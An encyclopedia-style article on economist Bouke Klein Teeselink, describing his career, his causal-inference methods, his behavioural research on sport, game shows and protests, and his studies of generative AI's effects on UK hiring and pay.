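# Bouke Klein Teeselink: the career and research of an economist of AI and work

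## Training, academic posts and methods

Bouke Klein Teeselink is a Dutch-trained economist at King's College London who studies how generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request) affects work. He is mentioned in debates about AI and jobs mainly because of a 2025 working paper, a study circulated before journal publication. In it, he measured how hiring, pay and employment changed in the United Kingdom after ChatGPT appeared, which few people had then tried to do with British data.

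Klein Teeselink began studying AI only recently. He spent his first years as a researcher studying darts players, game-show contestants, voters and charity donors, and later applied the methods he learned there to the labour market.

### Education and the post at Yale

Bouke Klein Teeselink has a bachelor's degree in economics and business economics from Maastricht, an MPhil from the Tinbergen Institute and a doctorate from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, according to a short online profile in Social Science Encyclopedia. The Tinbergen Institute is the joint graduate school of the economics faculties at Erasmus University Rotterdam and Amsterdam's two universities. He finished its research master in 2017 and stayed on for the PhD.

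Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder supervised Klein Teeselink, according to *Placement Bouke Klein Teeselink* (2020), the Tinbergen Institute's notice about his first job. His field at the time was empirical behavioural economics, which studies how people actually choose, including when they depart from the careful calculation that textbook models assume. He and his supervisors also wrote together, and were circulating a paper on darts with Rogier Potter van Loon as early as 2018, according to *Bouke Klein Teeselink*, his entry in RePEc's index of economics research.

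He defended his thesis, *From Mice to Men: Field Studies in Behavioral Economics*, online on 11 March 2021. The Tinbergen Institute had announced in November 2020 that he would start a two-year postdoctoral position at Yale School of Management in January 2021. His time at Yale led to a collaboration with Gal Zauberman, a professor there, with whom he published papers on income and well-being in 2023 and 2025.

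### King's College London

The date of his move to London is less certain, but 2022 or 2023 fits the evidence. A two-year post at Yale would have ended around the beginning of 2023, and he was at King's College London by the time the university publicised the first of his papers with Zauberman in *Study finds money can buy more than happiness*.

He joined as a lecturer. In British universities this is usually the first permanent rank, and it corresponds roughly to an American assistant professor, the title Klein Teeselink used on an older version of his website. He is now a Senior Lecturer in Economics, the next rank up, according to his King's College London staff profile, *Bouke Klein Teeselink*. The promotion probably took effect around the middle of 2026. The introduction to an interview of 7 May that year, Singh's *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026),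 still calls him a lecturer, as does a news report from the same month, Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026). Editors often copy outdated biographies, though, so he may have been promoted somewhat earlier.

He works in the Department of Political Economy, which is part of the Faculty of Social Science and Public Policy and separate from King's Business School. The department includes both economists and political scientists, and he belongs to its research groups in quantitative political economy and in politics, philosophy and economics. He teaches one course on the economics of AI and another on evaluating public policy. The policy course is closely related to the methods explained below, because evaluating a policy largely means working out what would have happened without it.

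On his older website, Klein Teeselink described research on polarisation, gender favouritism and consumer decisions, using data on charitable donations, medication purchases, Black Lives Matter protests and game shows. He did not mention AI there. His current King's profile describes only research on AI, covering early-career workers' prospects, which occupations win and lose, how firms adopt AI, and how the supply of and demand for skills are shifting.

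### Other affiliations

Klein Teeselink is also chief economist of the AI Objectives Institute, a small American non-profit research laboratory. Its co-founder Peter Eckersley had been chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. On *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, he described the new organisation as one for work on AI and "transformations of capitalism". The interest in capitalism explains why it would want an economist. Its founders thought of markets and bureaucracies, like AI, as large systems that can pursue the wrong objective very efficiently, and the donation page *Ai Objectives Institute* still mentions all three in describing the mission. After Eckersley died in September 2022, the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over as leader. *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), published by the privacy professionals'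 association IAPP, reports the change and describes the aim as steering AI's objectives rather than slowing its progress.

His research in the post includes a study of job advertisements in 39 countries, written with Daniel Carey. In *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), King's College London presented the study as joint work by the university and the institute.

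He is an affiliate of the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In May 2026, the institute and the Policy Institute, also at King's, published *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, a survey of what the British public expects AI to do to jobs.

He is also S&P Global Research Fellow at the University of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, which is based at Harris Manchester College. S&P Global, a company that sells credit ratings and financial data, funds the fellowship. His Oxford biography, *Dr. Bouke Klein Teeselink*, is almost entirely about AI and labour markets, although his earlier papers on income and well-being seem a more obvious link to the centre. It also lists the Financial Times, The Economist, Nature, The Guardian, Reuters and Forbes among the outlets that have covered his research. Some of that coverage was of work outside AI, including his paper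 on the Black Lives Matter protests, which The Economist, The Guardian and Nature all covered.

### Natural experiments

The ideal way to test whether AI reduces employment would be to give AI to a random half of a thousand firms and compare the two groups' staff numbers a few years later. Nobody can run that trial on an economy, so economists usually rely on natural experiments, which are real situations where chance or rules vary one factor, allowing researchers to measure its effect.

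Sport and television offer many such situations, because the rules are fixed, the stakes are real and somebody records every move. For example, basketball scores can help test whether being behind makes a team try harder. Teams that lead at half-time usually win, but mostly because they are better, so comparing all leaders with all trailers doesn't show the effect of being behind. Teams one point ahead and teams one point behind are about equally good, and a single lucky shot may have decided which one leads. If teams that are barely behind win more often than teams that are barely ahead, extra effort is a reasonable explanation. Klein Teeselink and his two supervisors used this kind of comparison in a paper on four sports.

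In a 2020 notice, the Tinbergen Institute described his material as "large, naturally occurring data". Such data provide a natural experiment only when something close to chance separates the groups being compared. Without that, even ten million records of badly matched teams would give a researcher a very precise but wrong estimate.

The arrival of ChatGPT is only partly a natural experiment. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and British employers had no say in the date. But it reached every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. The amount of work that ChatGPT could do was also not randomly distributed across firms. Software companies and accountants had far more of it than builders and restaurants, and these businesses differ in many other ways.

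### Difference-in-differences

The standard answer to that problem is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. In Klein Teeselink's UK study, the affected group is firms and occupations with high AI exposure. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. He told Singh that he takes exposure scores other researchers have calculated for each occupation, averages them over everyone in a firm, and then follows high-exposure and low-exposure firms from before ChatGPT's release to after it.

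An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that exposed firms have 100 staff each on average before ChatGPT and 98 afterwards, while other firms go from 100 to 102. The estimate is the first change minus the second:

(98 − 100) − (102 − 100) = −2 − 2 = −4

The method gives a loss of 4, rather than the 2 seen by looking only at the exposed firms, because it uses the other firms' growth to estimate that the exposed firms would have grown to 102 without AI. Subtracting each group's starting point removes permanent differences between the groups, such as one being in London and the other in Leeds, while subtracting the other group's change removes the effect of anything that hit both groups alike, such as a recession.

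This calculation is valid only if both groups would otherwise have moved alike, a condition economists call parallel trends. Suppose interest rates rose in the same months and exposed firms, which borrow more, would have shrunk from 100 to 99 jobs even without ChatGPT. AI would then account for one lost job per firm, not the four calculated.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the event, so they check whether the two groups moved together for years before it. If they did, it is easier to believe that they would have continued to do so. Klein Teeselink told Singh that employment, new openings and salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed firms until ChatGPT came out, and then gradually diverged. This is good evidence against a difference that was already under way, but much weaker evidence against a new shock that arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT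 and fell mainly on the same firms.

A difference-in-differences estimate also cannot be read as a forecast of national unemployment, because it measures how far one group has fallen behind another. In the invented example, the exposed firm and the other firm together employ 200 people both before and after ChatGPT, so no jobs have disappeared overall, yet the estimate is minus 4. If the less exposed firms grew partly by hiring people the exposed firms no longer wanted, the method counts those workers twice, once as a loss to the exposed firms and once as a gain to the others.

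Real studies have thousands of firms and a sliding scale of exposure instead of two neat groups, so researchers usually fit an equation. A common form is:

staff = firm effect + period effect + β × (exposure × after) + error

"After" is 0 before the release of ChatGPT and 1 from then on. The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between firms, and the period effect accounts for changes common to all firms in a given month or year. β is the additional change that goes with higher exposure. If exposure is 1 for the exposed firms in the example and 0 for the others, β is minus 4, as before.

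### Instrumental variables

Exposure measures what AI could do in a firm. AI adoption, a firm's actual use of it, is often the more interesting question, but it is harder to study because firms and people choose whether to adopt. Klein Teeselink told Singh that high achievers tend to adopt the new tools first. If AI users then turn out to be more productive than non-users, some of the gap existed before they started using AI. Similarly, a company that is already expanding may have more money to spend on AI.

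One way around this is an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. His paper on the Black Lives Matter protests used rainfall. Rain keeps people home on the day of a march, but rain in June should not by itself change anyone's vote in November.

The calculation divides the difference in vote gains between dry and rainy places by the difference in protest turnout. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 in every 1,000 residents protested where it stayed dry and 10 in every 1,000 where it rained, and that a candidate later gained 2 percentage points in the dry places and 1.5 in the rainy ones. The dry places had 20 more protesters per 1,000 residents and the candidate gained half a point more there, which works out to a quarter of a point for every 10 additional protesters per 1,000 residents.

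The instrument has to move the cause by a fair amount. If rain had hardly changed turnout, the calculation would divide by a number close to zero, and small chance variations in the vote would produce enormous estimates. The instrument must also affect the outcome only through the cause. Rainfall can fail this condition because dry regions may differ politically from wet ones for long-standing reasons, so a careful researcher compares each place's rainfall with its own normal level. Even then, the estimate applies only to people whose turnout depends on the weather, not to committed activists who would march in a downpour.

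A usable instrument for AI adoption might be early access to a supplier's tools, if the supplier offered them in some regions a year before others for reasons unrelated to local business. Such cases are rare. Researchers can check in the data whether the early regions adopted more AI, but no statistical test can fully establish that early access affected jobs only through AI. They have to argue for that from knowledge of how the supplier made its decision.

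## Research on behaviour and politics before AI

Klein Teeselink wrote his papers on sport with his doctoral supervisors, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder. Jason Dana of the Yale School of Management joined him for two papers on a television game show. Georgios Melios, a researcher at the London School of Economics, became his usual co-author on politics.

### Pressure in darts

Economists usually expect people to perform better when more is at stake. Psychologists have documented an exception called choking under pressure, in which people perform worse because the stakes are high. In *Incentives, Performance and Choking in Darts*, Klein Teeselink, Potter van Loon and colleagues (2018) looked for choking in 29,381 darts matches with more than eight million turns. The Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization published the paper in 2020.

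Darts suits the question because each player throws alone. Both players start a leg, the basic unit of a match, with 501 points and subtract what they score with three darts per turn. To win the leg, a player must reach exactly zero with a dart in the narrow double ring or the inner bullseye. A player with 18 points left, for example, can finish with a double 9. The study covers turns in which a single dart could finish the leg, because the player then has no reason to do anything except try. In many other settings, people respond to high stakes by playing safe, which can look like poor performance.

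They then compared each player's attempts within the same match. Pressure was highest when whoever won the leg would win the match and the opponent also needed only one dart. It was lowest when the leg would not settle the match and the opponent could not finish on the next turn. Under the highest pressure, youth players were 9.4 percentage points less likely to finish, a large drop given their overall success rate of 36% on first attempts. Amateurs in the British Inter-County Championship lost 8.0 points from a success rate of 47%, and those in the Super League, a regional amateur competition, lost 4.6 points from about the same rate. Professionals lost 2.5 points from 53%, a drop that chance might explain (p = 0.07).

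Pressure hurt performance much less at the start of a leg, when players try to score as many points as possible. In legs that would settle the match, county amateurs scored 2.5% fewer points than usual in their first three turns and professionals 0.7% fewer.

The professionals may have held up better because experience taught them to cope with pressure, or because players who choke never become professionals. Klein Teeselink and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations. Following the same players from youth tournaments into professional ones would help. Other researchers have found choking among professional golfers, tennis players and biathletes, so the result may not extend beyond darts. Klein Teeselink and colleagues also lacked enough information on prize money to test its effect, so they studied the importance of a moment within a match instead. Their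 results are therefore only indirect evidence on whether higher pay would make workers perform worse.

### Whether trailing at half-time helps

In 2011, Jonah Berger and Devin Pope reported that being slightly behind at half-time could help a team win. They analysed more than 60,000 basketball matches and found that teams in the NBA, the main American professional league, were 5.8 to 8.0 percentage points more likely to win if they were barely behind than barely ahead. They attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain. The paper became influential partly because it seemed to show this bias in experienced professionals playing for high stakes.

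Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2020), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, repeated the test in Australian football, American football and rugby, and then returned to basketball with additional seasons and the women's professional league. Management Science published the final version in 2023. The authors used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in an outcome at a cutoff, here a tied score at half-time. Taking the home team's side in every match, they estimated:

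win = α + τ × behind + β₁ × lead + β₂ × (behind × lead) + error

"Win" is 1 if the home team won and 0 otherwise, "lead" is its half-time lead (negative if it trailed), and "behind" is 1 if it trailed. The β terms account for the ordinary advantage of a bigger lead, which can differ on the two sides of the cutoff. τ is then the jump in the chance of winning when a tiny lead becomes a tiny deficit. Berger and Pope's theory predicts a positive τ.

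| Matches | Number | Effect of being slightly behind (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 1993–2009 (original period) | 17,535 | +8.3 | 1.6 to 15.0 |
| Basketball outside the original study | 75,251 | +0.5 | −2.9 to 3.9 |
| Australian football | 21,567 | −2.3 | −7.0 to 2.5 |
| American football | 17,614 | −0.1 | −9.3 to 9.1 |
| Rugby | 13,085 | +3.6 | −4.2 to 11.4 |
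| All matches outside the original study | 127,517 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

Klein Teeselink and his co-authors reproduced the original NBA result with data they had collected independently, so Berger and Pope had not simply miscalculated. But the effect disappeared when they pooled the 127,517 new matches, and the interval for those matches excludes anything close to 5.8 points. They considered whether biased refereeing could explain the original result, since one NBA referee in that period was betting on games, including some he officiated. They couldn't see why this would produce a jump exactly at a tied half-time score, and concluded that the original effect was most likely due to chance.

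The four sports do not support this conclusion equally. If the true effect were 5.8 points, the chance of detecting it would have been 92% in the new basketball matches, but only 31% in rugby and 23% in American football. Given these results, Berger and Pope could still be right about rugby and American football.

Even for the NBA, the evidence against the effect is weaker than it appears in the table. The estimate is 8.3 points for the original period and 0.9 points for other seasons, but both figures are imprecise. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight, even if the true effect never changed. The paper's estimate for all its NBA seasons combined is 5.0 points, which is statistically significant.

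David Pipke has since challenged their conclusion. In *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning*, a 2025 preprint covering 546,628 professional games, he found the effect in American basketball of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in foreign leagues long after Berger and Pope's study. He thinks it faded in the modern NBA because leading teams learned to counter their opponents' extra effort. Klein Teeselink and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that experienced leaders should anticipate such a surge. Learning doesn't easily explain why they found no effect in NBA matches from 1987 to 1993, before the period Berger and Pope studied, though that estimate is imprecise. Berger and Pope's idea has not held up as a general rule about competition, but it may still be true of some basketball leagues.

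### Favouritism on The Price Is Right

Economists distinguish two reasons why people discriminate. A manager who rejects a female applicant may dislike working with women (taste-based discrimination) or may believe that women would do the job less well. The decision looks the same in both cases. *Taste-Based Gender Favouritism in High-Stake Decisions* (Atanasov, Dana and Klein Teeselink, 2024) separated the two using One Bid, a game on the American television show The Price Is Right.

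In One Bid, four contestants take turns to guess the price of an item, and the closest guess that does not exceed the price wins. Suppose the first three bid $500, $700 and $900, and the last contestant thinks the item costs about $800. The best bid is $701, which wins at any price from $701 to $899. The person who bid $700 can then win only if the price is exactly $700. The paper calls this a cutoff. A bid of $760 would win only from $760 to $899, losing the 59 prices from $701 to $759 without gaining any others.

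Beliefs about other contestants' skill cannot justify that gift. They can affect which gap a bidder chooses, since someone who thinks men are better at guessing prices might bid just above a man instead of a woman. But within the gap between $700 and $900, a bid of $701 wins at every price where $760 wins. If last bidders make such gifts more often to their own gender, a preference for that gender is the more likely explanation.

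Both male and female contestants on a TV game show favoured their own gender across 11,016 games from episodes broadcast between 1972 and 2021, according to King's College London's *Academics turn to TV gameshow for insights into gender bias* (2023). The last bidder made a cutoff bid in about 48% of games, and was 10% more likely to do so when the apparent leader was of the opposite gender. If that 10% is relative to the usual rate, as the wording suggests, the difference is about five percentage points. Dana presented an earlier version based on about 5,000 rounds. According to its abstract, published by the Tinbergen Institute (2017), contestants transferred an average of $147 in expected winnings to same-gender opponents.

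Engel, Nüß and Rudolph (2024), in *A Comment on "Taste-Based Gender Favouritism in High-Stake Decisions"*, reproduced nearly the same estimates from the original data. When they added three more years of episodes, which increased the number of observations by about a quarter, the effect became smaller and less statistically certain but kept the same direction.

It is much less clear how far the finding applies outside the studio. Contestants decide within seconds in front of an audience, and about half the time they don't make a cutoff bid, so many may not know the best strategy or may think it unkind. Klein Teeselink acknowledged that quick impulses may drive their choices, but argued that parole and stop-and-frisk decisions are also fast. He also suggested that favouritism might be stronger in more anonymous settings such as hiring. The game cannot be used to test that, and employers often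 have weeks to decide and colleagues to answer to.

Klein Teeselink and Dana also worked with van Dolder and van den Assem on another game from the show, the Showcase Showdown. Playing it well requires backward induction, which means working out what the last player will do and reasoning back to one's own move. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2023) found in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* that contestants systematically departed from the best strategy in more than 40 years of episodes.

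### The Black Lives Matter protests and the 2020 election

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, an estimated 15 to 26 million people joined Black Lives Matter protests across the United States. Earlier research gave conflicting predictions about how voters would react, because peaceful protest often wins sympathy while violence can push people towards candidates who promise law and order. *Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios (Political Behavior, 2025), estimates the protests' effect on the November 2020 presidential vote.

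They used rainfall as an instrument for protest size because Democratic areas were more likely to protest in the first place, which ruled out a simple comparison of counties with large and small protests. According to Dolan (2026), in *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, the data cover 3,053 of the country's 3,139 counties. The researchers matched protest attendance from 26 May to 7 June with daily local rainfall and the results of the last three presidential elections. They estimated how much unexpected rain reduced attendance, and then how much the resulting difference in attendance changed the vote.

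Counties with at least one protest moved 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points towards the Democrats. A separate difference-in-differences analysis of counties with and without protests also showed a Democratic gain.

The paper suggests that the protests changed people's minds, because it found no significant effect on turnout. That result alone doesn't prove it, since more Democrats and fewer Republicans could have voted without changing the total. But surveys also showed that fewer people in protest areas agreed that Black Americans should work their way up without special favours. Just after the protests, however, people in a Gallup panel of 85,106 adults became slightly less likely to identify as Democrats, though this reversed over the following weeks and months.

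#### Whether rain affected votes in other ways

The estimate is valid only if rain influenced the election solely through the protests. *Do political protests matter*, an earlier study of the 2009 Tax Day rallies, relied on the same assumption but used rain on a single day. Klein Teeselink and Melios used rain over almost two weeks, and two unusually wet weeks can affect more than protest attendance. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) identified 194 potential violations of this kind of assumption in research that uses weather as an instrument, and found that plausible ones are often large enough to overturn published results.

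Rain could also have affected votes through the pandemic. It keeps people indoors, where Covid-19 spreads more easily, and a local outbreak might have turned voters against President Trump. Rain might also have hurt newly reopened shops, leading voters to blame the president. Either effect would have pushed rainy counties towards Biden, but Klein Teeselink and Melios found that they moved towards him less than dry ones did. If either effect was present, it made the protests look less helpful to Biden than they were. Survey evidence also suggests that neither mattered much. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Black Lives Matter Movement, but not COVID-19, Encouraged Voters Toward Biden*, panel surveys of 3,000 people each showed that concern about discrimination influenced presidential votes, whereas concern about Covid-19 or the downturn did not.

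Farming is a harder case. If early summer rain improved harvests and farmers rewarded the president, dry counties would have moved towards Biden even without protests, which is the pattern the authors attribute to protest. Two weeks' rain probably has little effect on a year's farm income. Still, the possibility deserves attention because the authors found the strongest effects in smaller, mostly white counties with less formal education, many of which are rural.

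Coincidence is probably a bigger problem, because a weather system covers many counties at once, so 3,053 counties provide far fewer than 3,053 independent tests. For example, heavily Hispanic counties in south Texas swung sharply towards Trump in 2020. If areas like these also happened to have an unusually wet fortnight, the calculation would wrongly attribute the difference in votes to protests in drier counties. Checking whether the same rainfall "predicts" the change in votes between 2012 and 2016 would reveal long-running regional trends, but not a swing that began in 2020.

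Neighbouring counties can also influence each other's votes, so a standard calculation may credit one county's protest with an effect that came partly from the county next door. In a 2022 working paper, Klein Teeselink and Melios used a method that allows for such links and reported that the standard calculation overstated the effect by a factor of three. They were right to make the correction, but its size shows how much the estimate depends on the model of how counties influence one another. Using rain seems a reasonable way to estimate the direction of the effect, but a less reliable way to estimate its exact size.

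#### The claim that the protests were decisive

Data for Progress compared census tracts, which are much smaller than counties, in *Did Protests Harm Biden's Performance?* and found virtually no effect nationally. It also concluded that protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, probably reduced Biden's vote there. The national comparison is weak evidence against the Democratic gain that Klein Teeselink and Melios found, because a protest can influence people several tracts away. The Kenosha result is arguably consistent with their account, since the unrest there was violent and began in late August, leaving less time for a backlash to fade before the election.

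In King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* (2025), Klein Teeselink said that the movement "may have played a decisive role" in the result of the 2020 US presidential election. Melios told Dolan that Biden won Georgia by only about 12,000 votes and Arizona by about 10,500. But without both states, Biden would still have had 279 electoral votes, nine more than he needed. To fall short of a majority, he would also have had to lose a third state, such as Wisconsin, which he won by about 21,000 votes. Losing Wisconsin too would have left him and Trump tied at 269 electoral votes each.

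A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so even half the estimated effect would have exceeded the margins in all three states if it had applied to everyone there. However, the estimated effect was weaker in large cities, and many voters in Georgia and Arizona live around Atlanta and Phoenix. The protests could plausibly have decided the election, but the county estimates do not establish that they did.

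### Charity, distrust, well-being and disability benefits

Klein Teeselink and Melios also found that Americans give considerably more to charity when the party they oppose is in power, according to a summary on Klein Teeselink's King's College London profile. In *Origin of (A)symmetry* (Journal of Politics, 2025), they studied how distrust of the opposing party developed in the United States.

He and Gal Zauberman found that well-being varies less among people with high incomes than among people with low incomes. They called this the Anna Karenina income effect, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike.

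His earlier work closest to labour economics is a working paper with Melios on disability benefits that help with extra living costs and do not restrict employment. They found that these benefits do not discourage people from working, which suggests that if other schemes do, the cause may be rules that penalise work rather than the money itself.

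## The 2025 study of generative AI and UK jobs

Klein Teeselink turned to AI in 2025. Until then he had described his fields as behavioural economics, applied microeconomics and political economy. His papers on the Black Lives Matter protests and on distrust between parties also appeared in journals that year, but journals can take years to publish a paper, so he may have done that work earlier.

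Klein Teeselink's first study of AI, the working paper *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), was circulating by that autumn. Vickers called it new in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, an article in the parliamentary magazine The House that also mentions a government announcement from September. Klein Teeselink still had unpublished papers on discounts for medicines, disability benefits and immigration. He had also begun two more projects on AI, one about the expertise that automated tasks require and one about education choices. In his interview with Singh, he explained in detail how he studies AI and work, but not why he took up the subject.

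### How the study measures exposure

Klein Teeselink did not observe which firms used ChatGPT, so he relied on exposure scores built from other researchers' ratings of individual tasks. As he explained to Singh, a task counts as exposed if AI can get it done in about half the time people now take. An occupation's score is the fraction of its tasks that pass this test, and the firm's score follows from these:

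firm exposure = sum of the staff's occupation scores ÷ number of staff

Suppose 10 of a data analyst's 20 tasks pass the test and 4 of a receptionist's 20 do, so the occupations score 0.5 and 0.2. A firm with six analysts and four receptionists then scores (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.38. This simple version gives every task in an occupation equal weight, however much time it takes.

The ratings are judgements, and raters, human or AI, can disagree. Random mistakes would make exposed and unexposed firms look more alike than they are, which usually shrinks the estimated effect. They would not normally create a fall in hiring where none occurred. A shared mistake, such as overestimating what AI can do in every kind of desk job, is more serious. The study would then partly compare desk jobs with other jobs, and anything else that happened to desk jobs after 2022 could look like an effect of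 AI.

Other British researchers have found declines using different ratings of AI exposure. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), by Golo Henseke and colleagues, built a new index for Britain and estimated that job postings in mid-2025 were 5.5% below the level that earlier hiring patterns implied. In *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Egan used a third measure and found that vacancies in the most exposed jobs had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed. Disagreement between raters therefore probably doesn't explain the decline, though it may well affect the estimated size.

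Exposure scores also go out of date as AI improves. Klein Teeselink has since worked on an index of which jobs AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The index suggests that the next wave of AI may transform a very different part of the workforce, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026).

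### What changed after ChatGPT

Klein Teeselink combined millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. The data cover 75 million employment spells, each one person's time in one job, according to Serôdio's essay for the think tank British Progress, *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. Klein Teeselink then used difference-in-differences to compare more exposed firms and occupations with less exposed ones before and after November 2022.

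| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Total employment in highly exposed firms | −4.5% |
| Junior employment in highly exposed firms | −5.8% |
| Chance that a highly exposed firm posts new vacancies | −16.3 percentage points |
| Job advertisements in highly exposed occupations | −23.4% |
| Advertised pay in highly exposed jobs | −6.3% (£2,951) |
| Total employment in exposed firms with high pay | −9.6% |
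| Total employment in exposed firms with low pay | about 0 |

Vickers reports the first three figures. Knocks and Hodgson (2026) also report the fall in advertisements in *AI in employability*, a presentation for university staff at Bath. The pay figures and the split between high-paying and low-paying firms come from two less careful summaries, the blog post *UK's 8 Million AI-Exposed Jobs* by Can Robots Take My Job and a one-minute video by the agency WooGlobe. Klein Teeselink described the same pattern to Singh without giving numbers, so the direction of these results is more certain than their size.

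Advertisements fell most sharply for technical jobs such as software engineer and data analyst, but rose slightly for sales representatives and other customer-facing staff. Serôdio adds that the effects were worst in London.

The 4.5% is a difference-in-differences estimate, so it measures a gap relative to less exposed firms, not a net loss of jobs. It is unclear how exposed a firm has to be for the figure to apply. Vickers attributes it to "highly exposed" firms on average, but Serôdio attributes it to "maximally exposed" firms 18 months after ChatGPT's release. If it is the difference between firms with scores of 0 and 1, two more typical firms with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 would differ by only 0.9%.

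The claim that the losses fell almost entirely on juniors also needs some care. If senior employment had not changed, juniors would have to make up 78% of the staff for a 5.8% fall among them to produce a 4.5% fall overall. The study may define junior jobs broadly, or senior employment may have fallen somewhat too. The two figures may also come from separate calculations that weight large and small firms differently, in which case they need not add up exactly.

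Firms can shrink without dismissing anyone. Klein Teeselink's account emphasises lower hiring, although WooGlobe described junior staff as "axed". Suppose that 20 people leave a firm of 100 each year and it normally replaces them all. If it hires 15 instead, its hiring falls by 25% and its workforce is 5% smaller after a year, with no dismissals. This also helps explain why the effect on vacancies looks so much larger than the effect on employment.

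#### The two pay results

According to WooGlobe's video, average salaries rose by more than £1,300 even as advertised pay fell. Both can be true. A firm with six senior employees on £60,000 and four juniors on £30,000 pays an average of £48,000. If one junior leaves and the firm hires no replacement, the average rises to £50,000, although nobody has had a pay rise.

A similar change in the mix of jobs could account for some of the fall in advertised pay. WooGlobe also reports that advertisements for high-salary jobs fell by more than 34%. If well-paid vacancies disappear fastest, the average advertised salary falls even when no employer offers less for the same job. The 6.3% fall is good evidence of lower pay offers only to the extent that the study compares pay for similar jobs.

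Because the losses were concentrated in well-paid work, Klein Teeselink suggested in the paper that language models may reduce wage inequality. That could be true between occupations, since software engineers' pay would fall relative to cleaners' pay. But if the losses fall on juniors, inequality within the well-paid professions could increase.

### The American "Canaries" study

Klein Teeselink told Singh that his results were "super consistent" with those of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an "analytically very similar" American study by three economists at Stanford University. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and released their first version in August 2025. A year later, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarised a revision with data up to June 2026.

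Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers saw no widespread job losses across the economy.

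Hiring of people at the start of their careers slowed in both countries. The 19% figure covers young people in exposed occupations, while Klein Teeselink's 5.8% covers junior staff in exposed firms, many of whom do less exposed work, so the two figures measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little adjustment in base pay, but Klein Teeselink found lower advertised salaries. One possible reason for the difference is that employers can offer new recruits less without changing the pay of existing staff.

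The American team is more cautious about causes than many accounts of its work suggest. It calls the patterns descriptive. It also reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the divergence began before AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Its estimates that account for overall changes in each firm's hiring have also become more sensitive to technical choices.

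### Whether exposed firms actually used AI

A firm can have a high exposure score without using AI. Egan cites an official survey in which 23% of British firms used AI, and only 4% of those, or about 1% of all firms, had reduced their workforce because of it. Serôdio cites an international survey in which firms estimated AI's effect on British employment over three years at −0.14%.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a 4.5% loss, even one limited to highly exposed firms. If such firms employed a quarter of all workers, the loss would be 1.1% of national employment, eight times what the firms reported. Some of the difference could be people who found work at less exposed firms instead. Managers may also overlook AI's part in a decision not to fill a vacancy. Finally, something other than AI may have caused part of the decline.

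Studies that measure AI adoption offer some support for the result on juniors. Serôdio describes one by Harvard economists, who found that junior employment at American firms fell by 9% within six quarters of adoption, while senior employment did not change. King's College London's *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally* reports a later study by Klein Teeselink, covering 41 countries, in which firms that adopted AI increased total employment but favoured senior recruits over juniors. The shift away from juniors therefore appears whether researchers measure exposure or adoption, but the fall in total employment does not, so the 4.5% estimate for total employment is less secure than the 5.8% estimate for juniors.

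### Remote work and other shocks

Software developers, accountants and management consultants have jobs that AI can partly do, but they can also work from home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of the London School of Economics argue that remote work explains most of the decline in junior hiring. Remote juniors learn more slowly and take up more of their senior colleagues' time, so employers have less reason to hire them.

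Serôdio finds Lambert and Schindler's argument persuasive and sets out their evidence from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. When AI exposure and suitability for remote work are analysed separately, a one-standard-deviation increase in either is associated with a fall of 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI is between −0.4 and +0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

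This is a serious challenge to Klein Teeselink's interpretation, but there are two reasons not to treat it as decisive. First, working from home spread in 2020, but he found that more and less exposed firms followed similar paths until late 2022, so the effect of remote work would have to be delayed and happen to begin around ChatGPT's release. Second, jobs that consist of producing text or code on a computer suit both remote work and AI, so controlling for remote work may remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap in American data after controlling for remote work. The most useful next step for Britain would be to include both AI exposure and suitability for remote work in Klein Teeselink's comparison of firms.

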